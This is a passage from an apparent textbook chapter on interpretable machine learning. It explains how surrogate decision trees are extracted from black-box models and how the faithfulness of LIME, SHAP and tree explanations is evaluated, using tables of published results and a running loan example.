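TREPAN's splits can combine several tests. An m-of-n split holds when at least m of its n tests hold, as in "at least two of these three symptoms". TREPAN starts from the best ordinary split and adds one test at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as each addition separates the classes better. The lender's whole rule is one such split, 2-of-{steady income, no missed payments}. The same feature cannot appear in two of these either/or splits on one path, because finding inputs that satisfy both could be a hard logic problem.

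TREPAN stops splitting a node once there is 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it belong to one class. If every input so far has the same label, about 60 are enough, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Craven and Shavlik also limited the trees to 15 splits, the number in a complete tree of depth four, so that people could read them.

They compared the extracted trees with the networks and with trees that the algorithms C4.5 and ID2-of-3 had learned directly from the data. C4.5 uses ordinary splits, and ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n splits.

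| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

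Replacing a network with its TREPAN tree would have reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But TREPAN's trees were 1.1 to 10.8 points more accurate than C4.5's, a significant difference on every dataset except promoters. A tree that copies a network can predict real outcomes better than one trained on those outcomes, partly because the network smooths out noise in the training labels and partly because it can label as many inputs as the tree needs. The m-of-n splits cannot be the whole explanation, because TREPAN also beat ID2-of-3, which uses them too, on every dataset. TREPAN's advantage over both algorithms was largest on the smallest dataset and smallest on the largest, as we would expect if extra inputs were the main benefit, though this pattern rests on only four datasets.

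TREPAN's trees had 9 to 12 splits on average, compared with 11 to 155 for C4.5. But counting each test inside an m-of-n split separately, they had 21 to 36 tests and by that measure were larger than C4.5's on three of the four datasets. Craven and Shavlik consider the two kinds of tree equally comprehensible, but they didn't ask any readers, and ten different combinations of three tests can satisfy a 3-of-5 split.

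### More realistic inputs

Drawing every feature separately also creates inputs that could not occur, and the tree may use some of its few splits to imitate the black box on those inputs. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead draw inputs from a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the training data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Features vary independently within a cluster, but if one cluster has high incomes and large savings and another has low incomes and small savings, the generated inputs will preserve much of the correlation between income and savings.

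The mixture also makes it easy to generate inputs for a deep leaf. The splits on the path restrict each feature to a range, such as an age between 41 and 53. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster falls within all the ranges, picks a cluster with probability proportional to that amount, and draws each feature from the part of the cluster's bell curve that lies within the feature's range. An earlier method, Breiman and Shang's "born again trees" (1996), draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those that do not reach the leaf. If each split halves the data, that method would keep only about one input in a thousand for a leaf ten splits down.

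Otherwise the algorithm resembles CART. At each step it splits the leaf whose best split would most reduce Gini impurity, weighted by the share of inputs that reach that leaf. Bastani and colleagues compared its fidelity with that of CART, which generates no inputs. They measured fidelity by F1, a score that balances false alarms against missed cases and is 1 when the tree and the black box agree completely.

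| Dataset | Examples | Black box | Fidelity, extracted tree | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | random forest | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | neural network | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 366 | random forest | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | 366 | neural network | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | random forest | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | neural network | 0.842 | 0.820 |

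The extracted trees also did better on four regression problems and two control problems. Most of the margins in the table are small. The largest is on the dataset with only 97 examples, so generating inputs seems most useful when real ones are scarce.

A decision tree extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features had a branch for patients over 50 with high cholesterol. In that branch, the tree classed patients as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, and as high risk if they had none. A physician suggested that patients with these diagnoses had recently seen a doctor, who may have recommended ways to prevent diabetes. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from patients who were benefiting from it.

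Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the effect was present in both the forest and the data. None of the features in this part of the tree was among the forest's 40 most important by a standard global ranking, because they mattered only within one subgroup. Abdominal pain, for example, had almost no correlation with high risk overall (0.008) but a negative one within the subgroup (−0.098). This is a good reason to use a tree alongside global importance scores. The forest predicted the true outcomes poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, but a surrogate is still useful for finding flaws in a poor model.

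### Would a second extraction give the same tree?

Greedy trees are sensitive to small changes in the data because a different first split changes everything below it. Bastani and colleagues therefore used each of two methods to extract ten trees from the diabetes forest. They then compared every pair of trees, counting how often corresponding nodes had the same feature and threshold.

| Inputs sampled | Bastani and colleagues' method | Breiman and Shang's method |
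|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

Active sampling helps a great deal, but even with 20,000 inputs, a third of the nodes differed between one extraction and the next. Some of the splits in a single tree may therefore not reflect how the black box classifies inputs.

They also proved that the extracted tree converges on a single ideal greedy tree as the number of sampled inputs grows, provided no two splits are exactly tied. The loan model does not meet this condition because income and payment history reduce the impurity of the lender's decisions equally, so either could come first however many inputs we sample.

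The tie is harmless here because both trees make the same decision for every applicant. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (2026) shows how to recognise such duplicates. It treats trees as equivalent only if they agree on all possible inputs, not just the observed data, and keeps one tree from each group in its sparsest form. A node-by-node comparison would give the two loan trees a similarity of zero, so the figures of 0.52 and 0.67 may understate how similarly the extracted trees behave, although they do measure how different the trees would look to a reader.

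### One tree identical to a forest

All the trees so far are approximations, and a tree with 95% fidelity doesn't explain the black box's predictions in the other 5% of cases. But for random forests and other tree ensembles, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, construct the smallest single tree that gives the same class as the ensemble for every possible input.

A set of decision trees that votes by majority can be converted into a single equivalent tree. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) describes a simple way to do this, which attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each final leaf then corresponds to one answer from every tree and is labelled with the majority vote. The depth is at most the sum of the trees' depths, but the number of leaves can multiply with each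 tree added. Ten trees with eight leaves each could produce 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion, so the hard part is finding a small equivalent tree.

Suppose a forest of three trees imitates the lender. The first approves everyone with a steady income, the second approves everyone with no missed payments, and the third approves only applicants with both. The majority vote then matches the lender's decision. The trees have depths of 1, 1 and 2, so a single equivalent tree needs a depth of at most 4.

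To find the smallest one, Vidal and colleagues collect all the thresholds that the forest uses and cut the space of inputs along them into boxes, which they call cells. The forest's answer is constant within a cell, because none of its trees can distinguish between two inputs there. The example has four cells, one for each combination of income and payment history. A region is any rectangular block of cells, and the depth of the shallowest tree that is correct throughout a region R is

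depth(R) = 0 if all cells in R have the same class; otherwise the minimum, over all splits of R, of 1 + max(depth(left part), depth(right part))

In the example, a split on income creates two regions. The forest refuses everyone in one region, so its depth is 0. The other has one approval and one refusal, so its depth is 1. The whole space therefore has depth 1 + max(0, 1) = 2, half the upper bound.

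The algorithm solves each region once, stores the answer and reuses it whenever the region turns up again, a method known as dynamic programming. It also saves time when choosing a threshold, because a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. As the threshold moves to the right, the left part grows and the right part shrinks, so the algorithm can find the best threshold by repeated halving instead of trying them all.

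Even so, the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case. A forest with nine thresholds on each of nine features has a billion cells and more than four million billion regions. Just checking whether a given tree matches a forest everywhere is NP-hard, although checking whether two single trees match is easy.

Vidal and colleagues tested the algorithm on forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three. The table shows the average number of leaves. The pruned tree is a simplified version of the shallowest exact tree.

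| Dataset | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Pruned tree | Accuracy, forest | Accuracy, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 | 0.953 | 0.946 |
| COMPAS | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| FICO credit | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| HTRU2 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
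| Pima diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 | 0.746 | 0.750 |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 | 0.804 | 0.803 |

The size of a tree that exactly reproduces a forest varies widely between datasets. On HTRU2, a tree with about 12 leaves reproduces the whole forest, so a reader loses neither accuracy nor fidelity by using it. On breast cancer, the exact tree with the fewest leaves has 890, too many for a person to take in. The shallowest trees had an average depth of 9.3, far below the upper bound of 30, but a fairly shallow tree can still have hundreds of leaves.

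Most of the extra leaves cover inputs that never occur. For example, the forest gives an answer for a pregnant man, and an exact tree has to reproduce it. Pruning removes every split that has no training examples on one side, which reduces the average from 567 leaves to 33. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all the training examples, but it is no longer guaranteed to match on other inputs. Vidal and colleagues report the pruned tree's accuracy on the test set, but not how often it agrees with the forest there. On the breast cancer dataset, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, so the pruned tree and the forest must have disagreed on at least 0.7% of the test cases.

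Pruning can also hide which features a forest uses. If a forest split on home ownership only for applicants with a steady income, pruning would delete that split, because all of those applicants in the data own homes. This matters only if someone with a steady income and no home might apply later.

These forests were also much smaller than usual, and the experiments sorted continuous features into only ten levels. Finding the shallowest tree took 39 seconds for breast cancer and less than a second for the other datasets. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes for breast cancer. The running time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version of the algorithm still guarantees an exact match but not the smallest tree. Its trees were about 23% deeper than the shallowest ones, and it took less than a minute on a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 examples.

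### Recent work on exact and optimal surrogates

Another option is to shrink the forest without turning it into a single tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a method by Emine and colleagues (2025) that drops some of the trees and reweights the rest. The method searches for an input on which the smaller forest and the original give different predictions, adjusts the weights to correct the error, and repeats until no such input exists. The smaller forest then makes the same predictions as the original on every input, but it may still be too large to read.

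Two methods from 2026 relax the guarantee to allow more pruning. Yajima and Matsui require agreement only on inputs that resemble the data. Akkerman and colleagues narrow this further to such inputs on which the original forest is confident. This seems a sensible compromise for a forest that will only score ordinary cases, but it brings back the loan problem, because a smaller forest could replace income with home ownership and still meet the relaxed guarantee.

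A decision tree usually cannot reproduce a neural network exactly, so the aim is to find the best tree of a readable size. Greedy algorithms can miss it. Suppose a lender approved applicants who had either a steady income or a clean payment record, but not both. Splitting on either feature alone would leave both groups half approved, so no first split would reduce impurity, although a tree of depth two could reproduce the lender's decisions exactly.

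*Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that finding an optimal tree is computationally hard, but that faster computers have made exact algorithms practical and so made trees better surrogates. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that these algorithms can produce a surrogate without modification if the true outcomes are replaced with the black box's outputs. Several studies of trees trained on true outcomes found that optimal search improves accuracy by a few percentage points over greedy search, though the gain in a surrogate's fidelity could differ. SPLIT, a 2025 method by Babbar and colleagues, saves time by optimising the upper levels of the tree and splitting greedily near the leaves, where a bad choice affects fewer cases.

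Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, give the surrogate the same depth as the forest's trees but use more flexible, oblique splits, which compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. The lender's rule becomes a single split, x1 + x2 > 1.5. To keep the sums short, the method penalises features that the forest rarely uses. It also requires two cases to share a leaf in the surrogate if they nearly always share leaves in the forest, so the surrogate copies some of the forest's grouping as well as its predictions. The tree stays shallow, but a split that combines six features with different weights is much harder to explain to an applicant than a split on whether they have missed payments.

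### Fidelity leaf by leaf

A tree may match the black box almost perfectly in some leaves and do little better than guessing in others, which a single fidelity figure does not show. A simple estimate of a leaf's fidelity is the share of its training inputs on which the tree and the black box agree. This estimate is usually too high because the algorithm chose the splits to maximize that share.

Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, correct the tree's estimate using a third of the training data, which they hold out when training both the network and the tree. For each new case, their method (Venn-Abers calibration) adds the case to this set twice, first as if the network had assigned it to one class, then as if it had assigned it to the other. Each time, it fits a rising curve that converts the tree's original estimates into observed frequencies. The two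 curves give two probabilities for the new case, which form the ends of an interval. The interval is wide when there are few comparable cases, because the added case then makes a large difference.

They demonstrated this on a neural network that predicts whether a molecule blocks a liver enzyme involved in breaking down drugs. The network had over 91,000 parameters and was 76.4% accurate, and the tree that imitated it was 71.8% accurate. Three of its leaves show how much fidelity can vary:

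| Conditions | Tree's answer | Interval for fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Solubility measure LogP at most 1.2 | does not block | 0.961 to 1.0 |
| LogP above 4.1, and four other conditions | blocks | 0.929 to 0.995 |
| LogP above 2.5, and 47% to 56% of carbon atoms have only single bonds | undecided | 0.451 to 0.656 |

A chemist can use the first two rules as descriptions of the network and check them against established knowledge. The third rule shows where the tree found no simple pattern, though the network may still be right there.

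On 25 public datasets, fidelity averaged 88% and ranged from 73% to 98%. The uncorrected estimates were too high by 6 points on average, and by 19 points on the dataset with the lowest fidelity. After the correction, the average error was less than 1 point, and each dataset's overall fidelity fell within its average interval. The main drawback was that the network had less training data, which lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%.

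The intervals describe groups of cases similar to those in the calibration data, so a leaf that approved home owners with no missed payments would have an interval close to 1 despite using the wrong feature. Johansson and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a user would always know exactly how well the tree approximates the black box for every instance.

### Trees for a single prediction

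A tree can also replace the linear formula in a local explanation. Guidotti and colleagues introduced one such method, LORE, in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). It generates inputs with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines copies of the case and keeps the most suitable results. One half of the search looks for inputs close to the case that get the same decision, and the other half for close inputs that get a different one. Distance combines the share of categories that differ with the normalised distance between the numerical features. LORE then grows a tree on this balanced set and extracts two kinds of rule:

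- The path that the case follows through the tree gives the reason for the decision.
- Paths to leaves with a different decision, chosen to require as few changes as possible, show what would have changed it.

The lender refuses the applicant who has a steady income, a home and some missed payments. SHAP's attributions for this applicant cancelled out when the background was the whole population. LORE would return something like "if steady income and missed payments, then refuse", with the counterfactual rule "if steady income and no missed payments, then approve". The applicant would probably find these rules more useful, though they don't show how close the score was to the threshold. They are also only as reliable as the local tree, and a rule based on home ownership could still appear if the search did not generate the inputs that would disprove it.

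LIMEtree (Sokol and Flach, 2025) offers a partial guarantee. It keeps LIME's rows of ones and zeros but fits a regression tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME explains each class separately, and those explanations can contradict one another.

After growing the tree, one version of the method corrects its leaves. For each leaf, it finds the perturbation that reaches the leaf with the fewest features switched off, runs the black box on it and writes the output into the leaf. For example, the tree for the applicant with a score of 0.90 might split on income and then, for people with a steady income, on missed payments. The leaf for people without a steady income covers two perturbations, with scores of 0.20 and 0.10, and would normally hold their average, 0.15. Losing only the income is the smallest change that reaches this leaf, so the method replaces 0.15 with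 that perturbation's score, 0.20. The statement "without a steady income, your score would be 0.20" is then exactly true. But the tree also gives 0.20 for someone who has lost both the income and the clean payment record, whose true score is 0.10.

A complete tree, with a leaf for every combination of features, would be right about both. It needs 2^d leaves for d features, or four for this applicant and 1,024 for a photograph with ten superpixels. Both guarantees hold only if each row of ones and zeros corresponds to exactly one input. This is true of text and images, but not of tables with numerical columns, where many different incomes fall into the same bin.

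In Sokol and Flach's experiments, trees limited to two thirds of the maximum depth were more faithful than LIME on both images and tables. Correcting the leaves made the trees slightly less faithful on average for other perturbations, so on images they needed three quarters of the maximum depth to beat LIME. On tables, the corrected trees had poor fidelity even at full depth. The comparison somewhat favours trees, because a tree with limited depth can still be complex. With ten features, a tree of depth seven can have 128 leaves, while LIME's formula has ten coefficients.

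*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets readers query a large tree instead of tracing its paths. The tool works with both global and local trees. It translates each path into a set of linear constraints, so users can ask about cases they have only partly described. In the paper's example, a tree predicts whether water is liquid from the room temperature and the warmth added by a heater. If the user specifies only that the room is at −10 °C, the tool answers that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. A loan applicant could ask in the same way whether anyone with missed payments gets approved. For the lender's tree the answer is no, and it is reliable because that tree matches the model exactly. State and colleagues stress that answers from an approximate tree hold for the black box only if the tree's fidelity is high.

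## How can one tell whether an explanation matches the model?

Nobody can compare an explanation of a black box directly with the model's reasoning, because people cannot follow that reasoning. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They compare a surrogate's outputs with the black box's on new inputs, measure how well LIME's formula fits, check whether a method finds the features that a readable model uses, remove the features that an explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes, or rerun the method to see whether the explanation changes. A poor explanation can score well on any of these tests, and two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

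### Agreement on new inputs

The most direct test of a surrogate that makes predictions, such as LIME's formula or a decision tree, is its fidelity to the model on inputs not used to fit it. This fidelity is averaged over the test inputs, so the result depends on which inputs are used.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) measured how much this matters. Burger trained a neural network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then picked 50 locations where the network gave each class a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each location, Burger drew 3,000 points from a normal distribution, fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs as a surrogate, and compared the two models on 4,500 fresh points drawn in the same way. The last column of the table shows the share of a constant prediction's squared error that the surrogate removed.

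| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Mean squared disagreement | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 26% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 58% |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 79% |
| All points | 100% | 0.0536 | 74% |

The squared disagreement was twice as large near the explained point as it was overall. Only 4.3% of test points fell that close, so they had little effect on the overall average: (0.043 × 0.1094) + (0.174 × 0.0838) + (0.783 × 0.0437) ≈ 0.054. The surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average at the explained points themselves, which matter most to a reader of a local explanation.

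The gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Burger chose points on the class boundary, where a network's output tends to change fastest, and used surrogates that, unlike LIME, gave nearby points no extra weight. But a surrogate can still fit well on average over a wide neighbourhood and badly at its centre.

The test inputs may also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in census data, and 73% of the records then broke a physical constraint, mostly through negative capital gains or losses. When both are zero, as they often are, noise pushes at least one below zero three times in four. Agreement on such records is a poor guide to how well a surrogate matches the black box on real people.

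### Scores that are easy to misread

LIME calculates R², its measure of how well the formula fits, on the same perturbations it used to fit the formula, so R² doesn't measure the fit on new inputs. R² also measures error relative to the spread of the model's outputs. With an R² of 0.545, the typical error is about two thirds of the outputs' standard deviation, which is about 0.01 if the standard deviation is 0.02 but about 0.20 if it is 0.30.

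The median R² of 0.545 comes from *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026), which used LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. Patel then rounded everyone's age to one of three values before the forest received it. LIME's coefficient for age typically changed three times as much as it did between repeated runs, but the median R² only fell to 0.544. Two formulas can fit two slightly different functions equally well, so a steady R² is no evidence that the explanation has stayed the same.

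For SHAP, some researchers report a "fidelity" score that is even less informative. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, explained a neural network that detects faults in power systems. They obtained a fidelity of 1.00 and concluded that the explanations were faithful. Their formula was

fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between the prediction and the baseline plus attributions) / (variance of the predictions)

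Kernel SHAP forces this gap to be zero. The largest gap in Patel's 3,240 SHAP explanations was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. As Sarpong and Commey point out, methods that guarantee the right total pass such a test trivially. In the loan model, an explanation that gave home ownership the full 0.50 and the other two features nothing would also score 1.00, although the formula ignores home ownership.

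### Recovering features that matter

A stricter test is to explain a model that people can read and compare the explanation with what the model does. LIME's inventors did this in 2016 with reviews of books and DVDs. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, and counted how many of those words LIME's explanation included. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of them for both kinds of model on both datasets. A simpler method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, because changing a single word often leaves a tree's output unchanged.

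Recall measures the share of the features used by the model that appear in the explanation, without penalizing irrelevant ones. If a tree used four words to classify a review, a ten-word explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would have a recall of 100%. The test also ignores whether the coefficients have the right size or sign.

There are good reasons to doubt that this success carries over to complex models. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each word before converting the total to a probability, so it is already close to the linear formula that LIME fits. The limit of ten words also guaranteed that a short, correct answer existed. A neural network may rely slightly on each of hundreds of words, in which case no short list of words would be correct.

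A complex model may also rely on different features in different regions of the input space. *Regional Explanations* (2026) found that LIME and local Shapley values do not reliably detect which features matter locally in such a model. Suppose a lender approves older applicants if they have savings and younger applicants if they have a steady income. Half of all applicants are older, half have savings and half have a steady income, and the three traits are independent. An older applicant with both savings and a steady income is approved, and would still be approved without the steady income.

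| Method | Older | Savings | Steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Both methods give income some credit because they also run the model on younger applicants. LIME with a very narrow kernel would give it none. Both sets of numbers are calculated correctly, but anyone who read them as a list of what mattered for this applicant would be misled.

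Known-answer tests on large models are harder to build and have given mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small edit, so the researchers knew which features inside a language model the edit had affected. SHAP identified those features with an AUC of 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.52, hardly better than chance, when it removed something. A weaker signal from removals cannot explain the difference, because the paper's check on the model's output was slightly more accurate for removals than for insertions.

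### Removing the top-ranked features

If an explanation has found the features that matter, removing them should greatly lower the model's score for the class it predicted. Researchers call this drop comprehensiveness. If they instead keep only those features, the score should barely drop. They call this second drop sufficiency, and smaller is better. Both tests work on any black-box classifier and don't require a known correct explanation.

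Explanations of the same prediction can contradict each other. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.60 to anyone with a steady income or a guarantor, and adds 0.30 for anyone with no missed payments. An applicant who meets all three conditions scores 0.90. Income is the most important feature in one explanation of that score, and payment history is the most important in another.

| Feature named | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with only it | Sufficiency |
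|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| No missed payments | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The explanation that names payment history scores better on comprehensiveness, because the guarantor makes up for the lost income, but the one that names income scores better on sufficiency. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of three standard tests can rank explanations in opposite orders like this. The third test is infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change.

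Judged by infidelity alone, either of two explanations can come out better, depending on what the tester removes. For the loan applicant who scores 0.90, the table compares SHAP, using the reference (0,0,0), with LIME, using a very narrow kernel.

| Feature removed | Actual fall in score | Fall predicted by SHAP | Fall predicted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No missed payments | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
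| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

LIME's explanation matches the model exactly when the tester removes either feature alone, and SHAP's does when the tester removes both together. If these three removals count equally, SHAP's infidelity is about half of LIME's (0.027 against 0.053).

The result also depends on what replaces a removed feature. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) evaluates image explanations with two replacements because earlier work had found such scores sensitive to this choice. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a score based on replacing features with their averages. Changing LIME's sampling to take account of network protocols reversed the sign of this score in five of 12 comparisons and lowered LIME's average for neural networks from 0.28 to −0.07. These tests may also penalise a method unfairly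 if its scores cause more or less information to be removed than a rival's, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

Shanklin and colleagues argue that no single test has to be the right one, because "faithful" leaves several choices open: which inputs to compare, what change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. Someone then has to justify those choices for a particular use. US lenders, for example, must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting supported some of its choices but left others unresolved. Their argument seems right, and it implies that a paper reporting that a method is "more faithful" is incomplete unless it also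 states these choices and justifies them for a particular use.

### Running the method again

LIME and Kernel SHAP both sample at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. In Patel's study, the correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME with 5,000 perturbations and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP with 1,500 coalitions. Age's share of all attributions moved five times as much between LIME runs as between Kernel SHAP runs. With each method, the top three features typically stayed the same from run to run.

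Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran each method 50 times on 50 cases from each of four datasets. For each case, they counted how many of the top features could be ranked before the attributions overlapped too much between runs to put the features in order. When the model was a random forest, SHAP reliably ranked at least as many features as LIME in every case on two datasets, and in 96% and 74% of cases on the other two.

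Other studies show how much LIME's stability varies with the task:

- Burger drew a fresh sample from the same local pool of census records, and the top feature changed in 8% of cases.
- *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images, and the rankings of the top ten superpixels had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement.
- *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* reports identical top features on every run in six of 12 settings.

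Low stability is a clear warning, because at least some of the answers must be off. High stability proves much less. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an Explanation Reliability Index:

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Here Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations obtained after a small change. The change may be noise in the input, a redundant feature, retraining or the passage of time. An explanation that never changes has an index of 1, so a useless method that returns the same numbers for every input also scores 1, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. In one of their tests, such a method scored 1 for stability over time, although the features it selected had no predictive value. A gradient-based method scored 0.21, but its top features explained 87% of the variance.

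Another problem with the index is that it depends on the units used. With ordinary Euclidean distance, a drift of 0.1 in probability gives an ERI of 0.91, but the same drift expressed as 10 percentage points gives 0.09. The main benchmark table should also be read with caution, because it lists a negative drift for SHAP, which is impossible for an average distance, and because the best-scoring method has zero drift by construction.

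Explanations that agree across models can also be uninformative. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to sets of different models that predict about equally well. On a wine-quality dataset, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models and every test input. The paper attributes this agreement to LIME's failure to detect differences between the models.

An explanation can also keep its feature ranking while its attributions change. When Patel rounded ages to three values, the forest changed its decision for 5.8% of people. For 94%, the decision stayed the same, but SHAP's attribution for age changed more than it normally would from random sampling. The feature rankings before and after rounding had a correlation of 0.979. Some change in the attributions was expected, because rounding changed both the person's age and the ages in the background data.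 But checking only the ranking would miss this change, which matters to anyone who uses the sizes of the attributions.

### When methods disagree

Many users compare several methods, hoping that agreement will show which features matter. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method and 21 had often found that methods disagreed. The data scientists minded when methods disagreed about which features ranked highest, in what order, or in which direction they pushed the prediction, but rarely minded differences in the numbers, since LIME coefficients and SHAP values are on different scales.

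Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images.

- For a neural network trained on seven features of criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for multiple defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features.
- For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.
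- For images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

Sampling noise cannot explain most of this, because the explanations used enough samples to stabilize and the Shapley values for the defendants were computed exactly.

More recent studies also find that SHAP and LIME disagree. On credit risk, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ordered them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh for SHAP. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) found that the two methods picked very different features for the same courses. It also found that the amount of disagreement depended on whether one compared top-ten lists or full rankings.

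Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. For the loan applicant, income's share is 0.50, 0.30 or 0.14 depending on the version of SHAP, and each figure correctly answers a different question. There is an error only when a method misses its own target. A user can often tell the two situations apart:

1. Run both methods again with more samples. If the gap closes, it was sampling noise.
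2. Check that both explain the same output, use the same reference and fill in missing features in the same way. If they do not, they are answering different questions.
3. If the gap remains and both methods claim to compute the same quantity, at least one of them is wrong. With few features, an exact calculation can show which.

*XALIGN* (2026) is more hopeful and treats agreement across methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust. Agreement is some evidence of this if the methods could have failed in different ways. But LIME and marginal SHAP both use invented cases, so they can make the same mistake. In the example of the lender who treats older and younger applicants differently, both methods assigned importance to an income that could not have affected the decision.

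Few people have a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues asked 14 practitioners how they had resolved such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no clear method, and only two suggested measuring something like fidelity. A model's owner can also make such explanations misleading on purpose, so it matters who chooses and runs the tests.

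### Same outputs, different reasons

Most of these tests compare outputs, but people often read an explanation as an account of how the model reached its answer. Rudin illustrates the difference with COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS. The imitation depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same.

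Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race at all, beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. Suppose the real score falls steeply with age among young adults and then levels off. A linear imitation fits that curve badly, and because race is correlated with age in these data, it can use race to correct part of the error. The loan model has a simpler version of this problem, since a tree that splits on home ownership matches every real decision. Rudin's point shows that a feature in the imitation need not be in the original. It doesn't show that COMPAS treats racial groups equally, because criminal history could still produce unequal scores.

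Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked in *Surrogate Fidelity* whether people can learn about a closed model by studying an open one. They gave eleven language models from four families 3,270 yes/no reading questions, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how far each model's log-odds moved. They measured agreement by the squared correlation between two models, which is 1 for a perfect match. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Every pair agreed less on these effects than on predictions.

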